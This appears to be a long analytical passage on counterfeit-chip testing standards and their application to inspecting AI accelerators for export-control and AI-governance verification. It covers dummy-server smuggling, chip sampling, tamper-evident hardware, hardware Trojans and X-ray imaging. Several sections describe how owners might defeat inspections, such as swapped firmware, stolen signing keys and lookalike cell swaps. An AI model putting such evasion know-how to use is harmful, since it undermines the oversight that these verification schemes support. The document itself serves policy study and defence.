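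Robb Hammond, AERI's president and a former chair of the committee behind AS6081, raised the complaint about testing cheap parts in AERI's *What you need to know about the newly released AS6171*. He expected many companies to make the new tests mandatory for their suppliers. If the method for scoring risk was poor, he wrote, a buyer might pay excessive fees to test a component for a Defense Department coffee maker. Large companies with their own test plans might also have to pay for a second procedure. He was more concerned that a critical aircraft part might get too little testing.

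The standard's defenders can point to its risk tiers. In Tehranipoor's outline, a very-low-risk part gets visual inspection, marking tests, XRF and a basic electrical check, but no X-ray imaging, and its package isn't opened. Azarian cites a Pentagon instruction that anti-counterfeiting measures must balance the risk against their cost and their effect on military readiness, and suggests that accrediting laboratories may save customers some audits. These answers depend on somebody scoring the risk correctly, because otherwise even a coffee maker's chip gets the full default sequence of tests.

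### When testing pays for itself

Suppose a lot has probability c of being counterfeit, the laboratory catches a counterfeit lot with probability s, and a missed one costs the buyer H. Testing then prevents an average loss of s × c × H. If T is the total cost of testing, including destroyed parts and delay, testing is worthwhile when:

**s × c × H > T**

*Counterfeit Detection Strategies* (2012), by the consultancy DfR, estimates c for four kinds of source. Each estimate is exactly ten times the one before, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The last column uses AERI's $400 for T and the round-robin sensitivity of 82 percent for s.

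| Source | Chance of a counterfeit | Harm at which a $400 test breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | 0.02% | About $2.4 million |
| Licensed distributor | 0.2% | About $240,000 |
| Known broker | 2% | About $24,000 |
| Unknown broker | 20% | About $2,400 |

If a missed counterfeit would cost $2.7 million, as in the THAAD case, testing a part from a known broker would prevent an average loss of about $44,000. The buyer could justify spending up to that much on testing, which is more than 100 times AERI's fee. If the part went into a coffee maker that costs $500 to replace, testing would prevent an average loss of only $82, even if the part came from an unknown broker, so the $400 test would not be worth buying.

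DfR's rule of thumb is to spend $5,000 to $10,000 on detection if a failure would cost $100,000. DfR derives this from a return of between five and ten to one, but that return implies a budget of $10,000 to $20,000. The rule also doesn't account for the source of the part. The average loss per lot from a $100,000 failure is $2,000 if the part comes from a known broker and $20,000 if it comes from an unknown one, so the same budget would be too high for a known broker but reasonable for an unknown one.

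If a laboratory wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine lots, and each false alarm costs the buyer $5,000 in searching for another source, false alarms add an average of $490 per lot from a known broker, more than the test itself costs. This raises the break-even harm from about $24,000 to about $54,000.

The price of the part affects the formula only through the samples destroyed, so a cheap part can deserve expensive testing. But AERI found that some manufacturers chose only free tests even though their products could not tolerate failures. A guide on the standards site emilspec sensibly recommends the costlier detection methods for larger units, such as avionics and computers, and for anything critical to safety or the mission.

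Price affects which tests make sense. Opening 59 parts to look for a 5 percent share of counterfeits destroys $118 worth of chips if each costs $2, but $590,000 worth if each costs $10,000. Tehranipoor also expects counterfeiters to put more effort into expensive chips, which makes physical detection harder. A buyer of expensive chips therefore has to rely on nondestructive tests of many parts, and those tests must be good enough to catch a careful forgery.

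## What would an inspector of AI chips be looking for?

A defense buyer tests a chip because it might fail in a radar or a missile. Governments that want to inspect AI accelerators mostly want to know whether the chips are where their owner says they are and what the owner is doing with them. The first concern comes from export controls that the United States already enforces, and the second from proposals to verify compliance with rules on AI development. In both cases the inspector needs to know that the hardware is genuine and unaltered.

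### Export controls and the dummy servers

The United States requires a license to export advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to China and Hong Kong. Smugglers get around this by selling to a buyer in another country, who sends the goods on. In a Florida case that Courthouse News reported, prosecutors say the defendants exported 400 Nvidia GPUs bound for China through Thailand and Malaysia. An obvious check is to visit the foreign buyer and look for the hardware.

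A much larger case shows how such a visit can fail. The Justice Department's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, and two other men. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction in 2024 and 2025, and posed as the end user while a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China.

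To hide the missing servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummies, or nonworking replicas. They put dummies in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, then reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The reuse suggests the audit hadn't exposed them. Before the government's visit, one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked everything in the manufacturer's boxes.

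Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the later staging to December 2025 and notes that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, which prosecutors have not charged. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

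The stickers served the same purpose as a false part number on a remarked chip, but an inspector would not have needed a parts laboratory's equipment. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, switching on any one of them would have exposed the scheme. If only one in ten had been a dummy, the inspector would have needed to switch on 29 servers, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The defendants also had time to prepare, so they would have found it harder to fool an inspector who arrived unannounced.

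### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require exporters to track chips electronically. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, possibly including periodic location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense authorization bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

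In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include the act in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But shortly before Scott gave his approval, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its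 Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

Tracking would make dummies much less useful, because a nonworking dummy can't report its location, and the real server would either report from China or stop reporting. But a smuggler who can stage thousands of dummies may also try to make the real servers send false reports. The inspector would then have to find out whether someone had tampered with the hardware or software that produces the reports.

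### Sampling chips to check how they were used

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes in detail how inspectors could verify limits on the training of large AI models. Firmware on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory at the time. Owners would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints match the records.

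Shavit doesn't think remote reports from the chips would be enough against a determined owner. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, including attestation, the signed statement in which a device identifies itself and its firmware. He expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. So he proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either where they are installed or at a neutral site, where the owner would send them after removing the data storage.

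The inspector would first confirm that the serial number, often burned into the chip, matches that of the chip chosen for the sample. A match also shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. Then the inspector would read the log and check the logging mechanism for physical tampering.

The sample size comes from the same formula used for counterfeit parts. Suppose the limit on training is about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Fingerprints from before the run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that continues for at least another 10²⁵ operations. Doing that extra work in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the owner's stock.

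If each chip records a fingerprint once every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those chips will hold at least one after 30 days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence is 0.038 × 0.95, or about 3.6 percent. A sample of 63 chips every 30 days has a 90 percent chance of including at least one such chip. Shavit finds that stretching the run over more time barely helps the owner, because the run would need fewer chips but inspectors would have more chances to sample each one.

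His table of samples per year shows how much the burden depends on the limit:

| Limit on training, in operations | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

For a given limit, an inspector has to sample a roughly constant fraction of the chips in a stock. Inspectors of electronic parts don't have to do this for large lots, but a training run of a given size needs a certain number of chips, and that number is a smaller share of a larger stock.

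Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations across 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, which leaves two hours for each chip. Laboratories that test defense parts can spend several hours on a part that goes through every test, so two hours may be too little to search convincingly for tampering.

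The formula also assumes that an inspector who examines a tampered chip will notice the tampering. If the owner had disabled logging on all 3,800 chips, a sample of 63 would include at least one of them about 91 percent of the time. But an owner would probably use the same method on every chip, so an inspector who missed it on one would probably miss it on the others, just as a laboratory would with parts whose coating resists its solvents. False alarms matter too. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1 percent of untouched chips, an honest owner facing 771 inspections a year would come under suspicion about eight times.

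Shavit assumes that the owner will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A substantial risk of discovery may be enough to deter such an owner, even if inspections don't catch everything. His proposal would also give inspectors a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Buyers of obsolete parts have no such directory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at the 14-nanometer level or better, so governments could count new chips where they were made. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features that his method needs.

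### Protection built into the hardware

Inspectors would have less to look for if chips were harder to alter. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that would stop a data-center chip from running without up-to-date firmware. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a license that its maker or a regulator renews periodically. Many chips already have parts of this system, but makers don't usually design those parts to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

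The CNAS report therefore suggests making chips tamper-evident first, so that any attempt to alter one leaves a permanent mark. It suggests this could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later chips could come closer to being tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections. The report estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to add adequate hardware security.

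*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a faster route, in which a firmware update adds the license requirement to existing chips. Chips with the necessary security features could support this within a year. But an owner who can replace the firmware can remove the requirement.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious design called flexHEG. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it, a sealed enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and a second processor that checks how the accelerator is used. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret key that the device uses to sign its reports, and could also blow microscopic fuses and permanently disable the accelerator.

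How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification if nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. A rule that restricts the accelerator's future use needs an enclosure that reacts immediately to tampering, since an inspector who arrives months later can't undo a forbidden training run.

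With flexHEG, inspectors would mostly examine seals. Opening an enclosure to check the chip inside would presumably trigger the same reaction as an attack and, like decapsulation, ruin the sample. Inspectors would also need to know what an untouched enclosure looks like, just as a parts laboratory needs a known-good sample.

Other proposals rely more on monitoring the data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends joint monitoring of data-center entrances and rates it feasible within two years. It also suggests that inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to see whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes cameras for similar reasons, along with checks during construction for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

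Who controls the footage matters. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the dummies. The footage became evidence for prosecutors, but it could have prevented the deception if it had reached the inspectors in time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow data centers to keep running existing AI services but prohibit large-scale training. One of its options is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast connections. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had removed the limit or added connections that bypass it.

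*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that rules on data centers could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes would place separate, special-purpose verification hardware in data centers. This would reduce the need to trust every accelerator, but inspectors would have to be sure that the verification hardware was genuine and that no accelerators were running unmonitored.

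The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. The highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware samples, and the testing is the closest match to what a parts laboratory does. The scheme's designers judged the highest levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The two assessments are compatible because governments already know how to send inspectors to count servers, but proving that none of the chips has been altered is much harder.

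### Three targets for the inspector

An inspector would look for three kinds of problem, drawn from the smuggling case and the proposals. A "unit" here can be a chip, a board or a whole server.

A unit may have a **false identity**. It may be an empty dummy, a cloned chip, or a real but different product with a false label. In the parts trade, the seller usually wants to pass off a poor chip as a better one. An exporter hiding a diversion wants a box with no working chip in it to stand in for a chip that was shipped elsewhere. An owner might also want to pass off a powerful accelerator as a weaker one that the rules don't cover.

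A working clone of a leading accelerator would be extremely hard to make, and a smuggler doesn't need one if inspectors only read labels. A more capable smuggler might install an older accelerator under the serial number of a newer one. This would pass if the inspector only checks that the server switches on, but it should fail if the inspector reads the identity burned into the chip or measures its speed.

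An inspector would look for **physical alterations** to the chip, board or enclosure of a genuine unit. Someone might make these changes to disable logging, bypass a license check, remove a limit on connections, or extract the key that signs the device's reports. A stolen key is particularly damaging because the owner can then forge reports without the chip.

Shavit's plan depends on alterations leaving visible damage, but some attacks leave none. He mentions side-channel attacks, which can recover a chip's key by measuring effects of its operation, such as its power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical and non-intrusive attacks, possibly by states, as an open problem. If someone stole a key without opening the package, the chip could look undamaged to an inspector even though its log was false.

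Alterations can also be innocent. A technician who replaces a failed component on an accelerator board leaves new solder, much as a counterfeiter does when reworking a part. Inspectors would need repair records to tell repairs from tampering, and a cheating owner could falsify those records.

An inspector would look for swapped firmware, where the chip and board are genuine and unaltered but the device runs software that omits the logging, location check or license requirement. This may be the most attractive kind of tampering for an owner, since it could be done without soldering and undone before an inspection. Chips can refuse firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature, but that doesn't exclude older versions that the maker signed before it added the new rules. Shavit therefore wants chips that can't return to an earlier version. He also wants them to report remotely that they have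 installed the update, so that an owner can't wait to install it until just before the inspector arrives.

Even the chipmaker's latest signed firmware may be suspect if the inspecting government thinks the maker is cooperating with the chip's owner. Shavit raises the possibility that the two build in a hidden way to turn off logging. The serial number, package and firmware signature would then all be correct, and comparing the unit with a known-good sample from the same maker would show no difference.

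## Can the physical and electrical tests find a cloned or altered accelerator?

The tests that laboratories use on counterfeit parts should also expose an accelerator that is empty, mislabeled or much weaker than its label indicates. These tests are far less likely to find a small change to a genuine unit. Microscopes and X-rays can find some of these changes, but researchers have so far had to destroy the chip or scan only a tiny area of it.

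### The unit an inspector would have to open

A data-center accelerator usually combines one or more large processor dies with several stacks of memory dies. The processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects the processor to its memory. The interposer rests on the base of the package, which is soldered to a circuit board with its own power circuits and smaller chips. A heat sink covers the top, and some designs have a metal lid beneath it. A server typically holds several accelerators.

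A technician has to stop the unit's work, take the server out of the rack and detach the heat sink just to see the package. Reattaching the heat sink takes fresh thermal material and a test under heavy load, because a badly fitted one will let the chip overheat. Taking the package off its board is much riskier, because the technician has to melt all the solder joints underneath and later make new ones. Even if the unit survived, the next inspector might mistake the reworked solder for tampering. It therefore makes sense to leave the package on its board if the unit has to go back to work. The inspector should expect to pay for any unit that undergoes a more invasive test.

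AS6171 covers only part of an accelerator. SAE wrote its visual-inspection method for ordinary leaded components, microcircuits, multi-chip modules and hybrids, and warns that other parts may need checks the method does not specify. An accelerator package is a kind of multi-chip module, but a board full of components falls outside these categories. In 2022 the SAE committee was developing a separate method for assemblies, AS6171/23.

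The table applies the familiar tests to an accelerator. The entries are inferences from how each test works on ordinary chips.

| Test | What it could show | Effect on a working unit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and records | A serial number that the maker never issued, or that two units share | None |
| Visual inspection | Moved labels, missing or added components, reworked solder | Heat sink comes off |
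| Solvents and scraping | A false coating on a plastic surface, but little on a metal lid | May scar the surface |
| XRF | The wrong solder or lid material | None once exposed |
| X-ray imaging | Missing dies or memory stacks, changes inside the board | None within the maker's dose limit |
| Acoustic microscopy | Layers that came apart when someone removed a lid | Heat sink comes off, and the package gets wet |
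| Running a known calculation | Speed, memory capacity, power use | None |
| Opening the package | Markings and layout of each die | Destroys it |

AS6171's default DC tests would be awkward to perform on an accelerator because its contacts are hard to reach between the package and the board. The inspector can instead test the accelerator by running it. The laboratory would have to write a test program for an obsolete chip, but not for an accelerator, because ordinary AI software already exercises nearly everything an accelerator does.

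### Empty boxes and weaker chips

A timed calculation detects both a dummy and an older accelerator relabeled as a newer one. If the genuine model finishes a standard calculation in 60 seconds and the older one needs 150, no sticker or altered software can make the older chip finish it in 60.

The owner could still cheat by storing answers in advance or passing the work to a genuine accelerator elsewhere. The inspector should therefore choose the inputs on the spot, check the answers, and disconnect the unit from the network and from other accelerators in the same server.

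Speed is much less informative if the owner wants to pass off a powerful accelerator as a weaker one that the rules don't cover, because the owner can make any chip run slowly. The inspector could look at the die, but the maker could sell the same die in several grades, as makers of ordinary chips do. In that case, the inspector would need the chip's individual identifying number and the maker's record of what it sold under that number.

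*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to look at a die without opening or unsoldering the package. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some of that light with its infrared filter removed. Huang shone infrared light through the back of a chip and photographed the reflection from the lowest metal layers, just above the transistors, using exposures of several seconds.

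One of his chips was a touchscreen controller from older iPhones, still attached to its circuit board. The image covers the whole die, which is 3.9 millimeters wide, at about 1.7 micrometers per pixel, and clearly shows the memory arrays, the data converters and the areas of general logic. A second chip, a processor about 8 millimeters wide made on a 55-nanometer process, gave similar results, and the imaging did not require damaging either chip.

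This method could quickly tell accelerator models apart, because their large blocks would have different layouts. Huang expects an inspector could measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on a process finer than 10 nanometers. The back of the silicon must be bare, though, so the technician would have to remove any lid as well as the heat sink. Infrared light also reflects off metal, so the image would show only the nearest die in a stack of memory.

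Huang wanted such a method because even a genuine label doesn't establish what is in the package, and that reason applies to accelerators too. He once opened a set of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity and found a wide variety of chips inside.

### Copies of a leading chip

A complete clone of a leading accelerator would have to reproduce the processor die, the memory stacks, and the interposer that joins them. Copying the die takes the design and a factory comparable to the one that made the original. Few such factories exist, and a government or company with one could make accelerators of its own design, so it would have little reason to forge someone else's.

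A copy made with an older manufacturing process would be easier to catch. Transistors made that way take up more area and use more power, so the copy would have a larger die, run slower, or both. X-ray or infrared imaging could reveal the die's size, and a timed calculation could reveal the lost speed.

Overproduced accelerators, like other overproduced parts, could pass every physical and electrical test. An inspector could find them only by comparing serial numbers with the maker's records or by monitoring production at the factory.

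### Changes to the board

An owner who wants to alter a finished accelerator will probably find the board easier to reach than the die. They could add a component, cut a connection or attach a wire to a test point. An inspector can see some of these changes with a magnifier and others by comparing an X-ray of the board with an X-ray of a known-good board.

The comparison will also turn up harmless differences. Some will come from repairs, and others will arise because the manufacturer revised the board during production or substituted an equivalent part when one ran short. If 15 of a sampled board's 2,000 components differed from the reference, the inspector would need the maker's list of approved substitutions to know which of the 15 deserve attention. An owner could also choose a replacement that looks identical to the original but behaves differently, and the inspector would then have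 to test or open the component.

Small boards and cheap components make it practical to inspect many units. But changes inside the main die are harder to find, and the parts standards are least developed for them.

### The committee's ten classes of tampering

AS6171 as issued excludes tampered parts, but a subgroup of its committee has worked on tests for them. In 2022 Azarian listed ten proposed classes of defect, giving only their names apart from some examples of unexpected emissions. The right-hand column below is therefore an illustration of how each might appear on an accelerator.

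| Proposed class | Possible case on an accelerator |
|---|---|
| T1. Unintended communication | A connection or transmitter that is not in the design |
| T2. Unexpected or altered netlist | Extra, missing or rewired circuits on the die |
| T3. Exploitable test feature | A factory test port that still gives access to the chip's internals |
| T4. Unexpected test sequence outcome | A wrong response to the maker's own test |
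| T5. Die-level hardware modification | A wire on the die that someone has cut or rerouted |
| T6. Unexpected software function or performance | Software that runs work it should refuse |
| T7. Unexpected software code | Code that is not in the maker's release |
| T8. Unexpected firmware operation | Firmware that leaves entries out of a usage log |
| T9. Unexpected security vulnerability | A flaw that lets an outsider read the chip's secret key |
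| T10. Unexpected emission or signature | Power use or heat that doesn't fit the work being done |

Three of the ten classes concern software or firmware, which X-rays and solvents can't reveal. The other seven require different kinds of evidence, so a laboratory that looked only at the die would miss many of the classes.

For altered circuits, the committee's main proposal is netlist assurance (AS6171/16). A netlist lists a circuit's components and the connections between them. The laboratory would first recover the netlist from a physical chip by design recovery. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016) covers that step. The laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, images them with an electron or optical microscope, and either compares the images or reconstructs the design.

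The laboratory would then check the recovered netlist for unwanted behavior. Azarian describes four approaches, based on how information flows through the circuit and what the circuit does. In principle, an analyst could use such methods to check whether data from the memory that holds a secret key can reach an outside pin. This wouldn't require a copy of the original design, which would be a major advantage over comparing pictures. But an analyst who doesn't know what the circuit is for may still struggle to recognize unwanted behavior.

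The other obstacle is the number of transistors. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024), advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, an 800-square-millimeter die would have more than 80 billion, and the laboratory would have to identify nearly all of them correctly and trace the wires between them.

No edition published since 2022 is known to include the taxonomy or netlist assurance. The British standards catalog still listed the 2018 edition of SAE's *Test Methods Standard* as current in August 2026. Netlist assurance could be among the finished slash sheets that Das said were waiting for release. The work has been slow. SAE already had netlist assurance on its roadmap in August 2019, along with a method for measuring a chip's radiated emissions. Azarian's 2022 list of methods in development left out the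 emissions method, and he listed tests of that kind, with a question mark, as possible future methods.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip's circuits. The best public evidence on finding one with a microscope comes from an experiment that Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the images from that experiment.

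The experiment used four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. Designers build such chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a small logical function. A "red team" swapped some cells for others in the chips' design files, leaving the silicon unchanged. This created the same mismatch that an altered chip would have with an unaltered file. A "blue team" photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope and used software to look for cells that didn't match the files.

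Dorschel and colleagues wrote a different matching program and ran it on the same images. The table compares the two methods on the swapped cells.

| Process | 2023 method: swaps found | False alarms | 2026 method: swaps found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

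The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 swaps, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. The newer method found all 24, but its designers worked with images for which the correct answers were already public, so they still need to test it on new chips. They say it reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their counts show a reduction on only two.

Someone has to check each false alarm, which is manageable for 91 but may not be for more than 5,000. The comparison takes little computing power. For the 28-nanometer chip, a laptop took about 20 hours to locate the features that the program compares, and an analyst needed two to four hours for a manual review. Those figures don't include preparing and photographing the chip, which takes expensive equipment and many hours of an operator's time, and destroys the chip.

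The red team had chosen its swaps at random, but a well-informed attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared cells by the positions of their vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots in the images. On the 28-nanometer chip, they found five pairs of cells with identical via patterns but different functions. The 90- and 40-nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometer chip had none, although some of its pairs came close. In most of the lookalike pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs for the same inputs.

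The researchers then altered the design of a small processor by swapping cells only for lookalikes. A few swaps disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs from using protected functions. The researchers never manufactured the altered processor, but they had images of nearly all the cell types involved, and inspectors using such images would not have seen the difference. Ordinary use might reveal this change, because any program that tried to use a protected function would succeed. A stealthier version that stayed inactive until triggered would need more swaps.

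Better microscopes will not fully solve this problem, because the cells look alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between cells with different functions was about 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue on finer processes, which is a plausible guess, but they had only one 28-nanometer example. If they are right, cells would be even harder to tell apart in the much finer circuitry of a leading accelerator.

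An attacker might also leave the shapes alone and change the doping, the added impurities that determine how the silicon conducts. Huang says that most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy and X-rays, can't detect such a change. Dorschel and colleagues say special electron-microscope techniques can make doping visible, but they expect using them across a whole die to be costly and difficult.

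Chip designers could make inspection easier by avoiding lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the 28-nanometer lookalike pairs from their processor design. The chip grew by 0.013 percent, its timing worsened by 0.047 percent, and its power use rose by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert the barred cells, but they would no longer resemble the cells they replaced. The test processor was small and ran at only 50 megahertz, so these effects could be larger for a much faster accelerator.

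### Which chips a factory Trojan would affect

The attacker in this experiment changes the design before or during manufacturing. An owner who receives finished accelerators can't swap standard cells, so this test is relevant only if the inspector distrusts the factory or someone who handled the design files on their way there. According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the files could make the change.

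The number of chips the inspector needs to destroy depends on which chips were altered. A change to the production files should appear in every chip made from them so, as with any uniform lot, opening one chip is enough if the microscope can reveal the change. But if the factory makes a few altered chips for one customer, the inspector has to draw the sample from that customer's delivery.

An owner who tampers with units one by one might alter only a few, so the inspector would have to test many units without damaging them. No method of imaging a die at the transistor level is suitable for that.

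### X-rays fine enough to see transistors

An X-ray method called ptychography may eventually fill part of this gap. An electron microscope images only the surface, so the laboratory has to strip a chip layer by layer. X-rays go deeper, but no existing lens can focus them finely enough to show transistors. In ptychography, researchers move the sample through the beam in tiny steps so that the illuminated spots overlap. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step, and a computer calculates the structure that would have produced all the patterns. Turning the sample and repeating the process gives a three-dimensional image.

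In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team X-rayed an Intel Pentium processor bought for about $50. They removed the packaging and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometers wide, which ruined the processor. The images, published in 2017, showed its copper wiring in detail. The team later developed a version of the method for flat chips, which tilts the chip so that the beam passes through less material. To test it, they put a small flaw into the design file of a 16-nanometer chip and compared the file with the X-ray image. The flaw was "immediately obvious", although the team knew that it was there.

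In 2024, Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland made 3D X-ray images of part of a chip at a resolution of 4 nanometers. They found that a slight wobble in the X-ray beam had been blurring the images, and corrected for it by taking many short exposures and grouping those in which the beam was in the same place. The sample, a piece of a commercial AMD processor, was less than 5 micrometers across, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours.

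The next table compares these scans with one made at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and reported in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022).

| Sample | Area scanned | Finest detail | Scan time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm chip, coarse scan | 0.3 mm square | 500 nm | 30 hours |
| 16 nm chip, fine scan | 40 µm wide | 19 nm | 60 hours |
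| Piece of a 16 nm chip, Argonne | 25 × 93 µm | 14 nm image elements | 12.5 hours |
| Piece of an AMD processor | Under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours |

An accelerator die is much larger than the samples in these scans. At the speed in the table, the coarse scan would take about 30 years to cover an 800-square-millimeter die, and its 500-nanometer resolution would show only the larger wiring. Physics Today reports that an upgrade of the Swiss X-ray source could in theory shorten the 40-hour scan to an hour. At an hour per piece, one microscope would still need more than 4,000 years to scan the whole die.

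Levi and Aeppli expect much brighter X-rays to let them do a coarse survey of a square centimeter, at a resolution of 250 nanometers, in under 30 hours. At that rate, an 800-square-millimeter die would take about ten days, but a die that size would not fit in their microscope, which can scan at most 1.2 by 1.2 centimeters. The Swiss Light Source upgrade is now complete. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics and a fast shutter for the stronger beam but gives no new scan times.

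Levi and Aeppli suggest scanning only the areas of interest. For an accelerator, that could mean the circuits that store its key or record its use. An inspector would have to know where those circuits are, and would not find a Trojan elsewhere on the die.

An accelerator may not survive ptychography, though researchers often call the technique nondestructive because they don't have to strip the chip's layers. The two most detailed images of commercial processors came from pieces cut out of them. In a more recent experiment at a German X-ray source, *BeST* (2026), researchers exposed the die of a 40-nanometer microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning it. Levi and Aeppli say that their method for flat chips does no damage, but they don't report running a chip after the scan, and they mention that too much X-ray exposure can deform the structure.

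The sample would also have to travel, because ptychography of this quality needs an X-ray source the size of a building. Huang points out that many strangers handle a chip on the way there and back, and an owner might reasonably refuse to reinstall an accelerator that had spent a month in a foreign laboratory. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports X-ray imaging on a smaller laboratory machine at a resolution of about 80 nanometers, which is enough to distinguish wiring from the material around it but not to see individual transistors in a modern chip.

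Huang proposes a cheaper combination of tests: a self-test of the chip's logic and an infrared photograph. A Trojan could include extra circuits that fake the right answers to the self-test. Huang argues that if the result depended on enough of the chip's internal state, those circuits would have to be large enough to show up in the photograph. He bases this on a rough calculation rather than an experiment. The proposal also assumes that the maker has built a suitable self-test into the chip, and chips made with finer processes would need a more demanding test.

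### Who would supply the reference

Nearly all of these methods require comparing the accelerator with the maker's design files or a known-good unit.

Comparison with a known-good unit is enough to find changes an owner has made to a finished accelerator, because the owner never handled the reference unit. It can't reveal a Trojan that the factory put into every chip, since the reference would contain it too. To find one, the inspector needs design files that have not been falsified. Dorschel and colleagues assume the files are genuine, which leaves out the collusion between maker and owner that Shavit considers.

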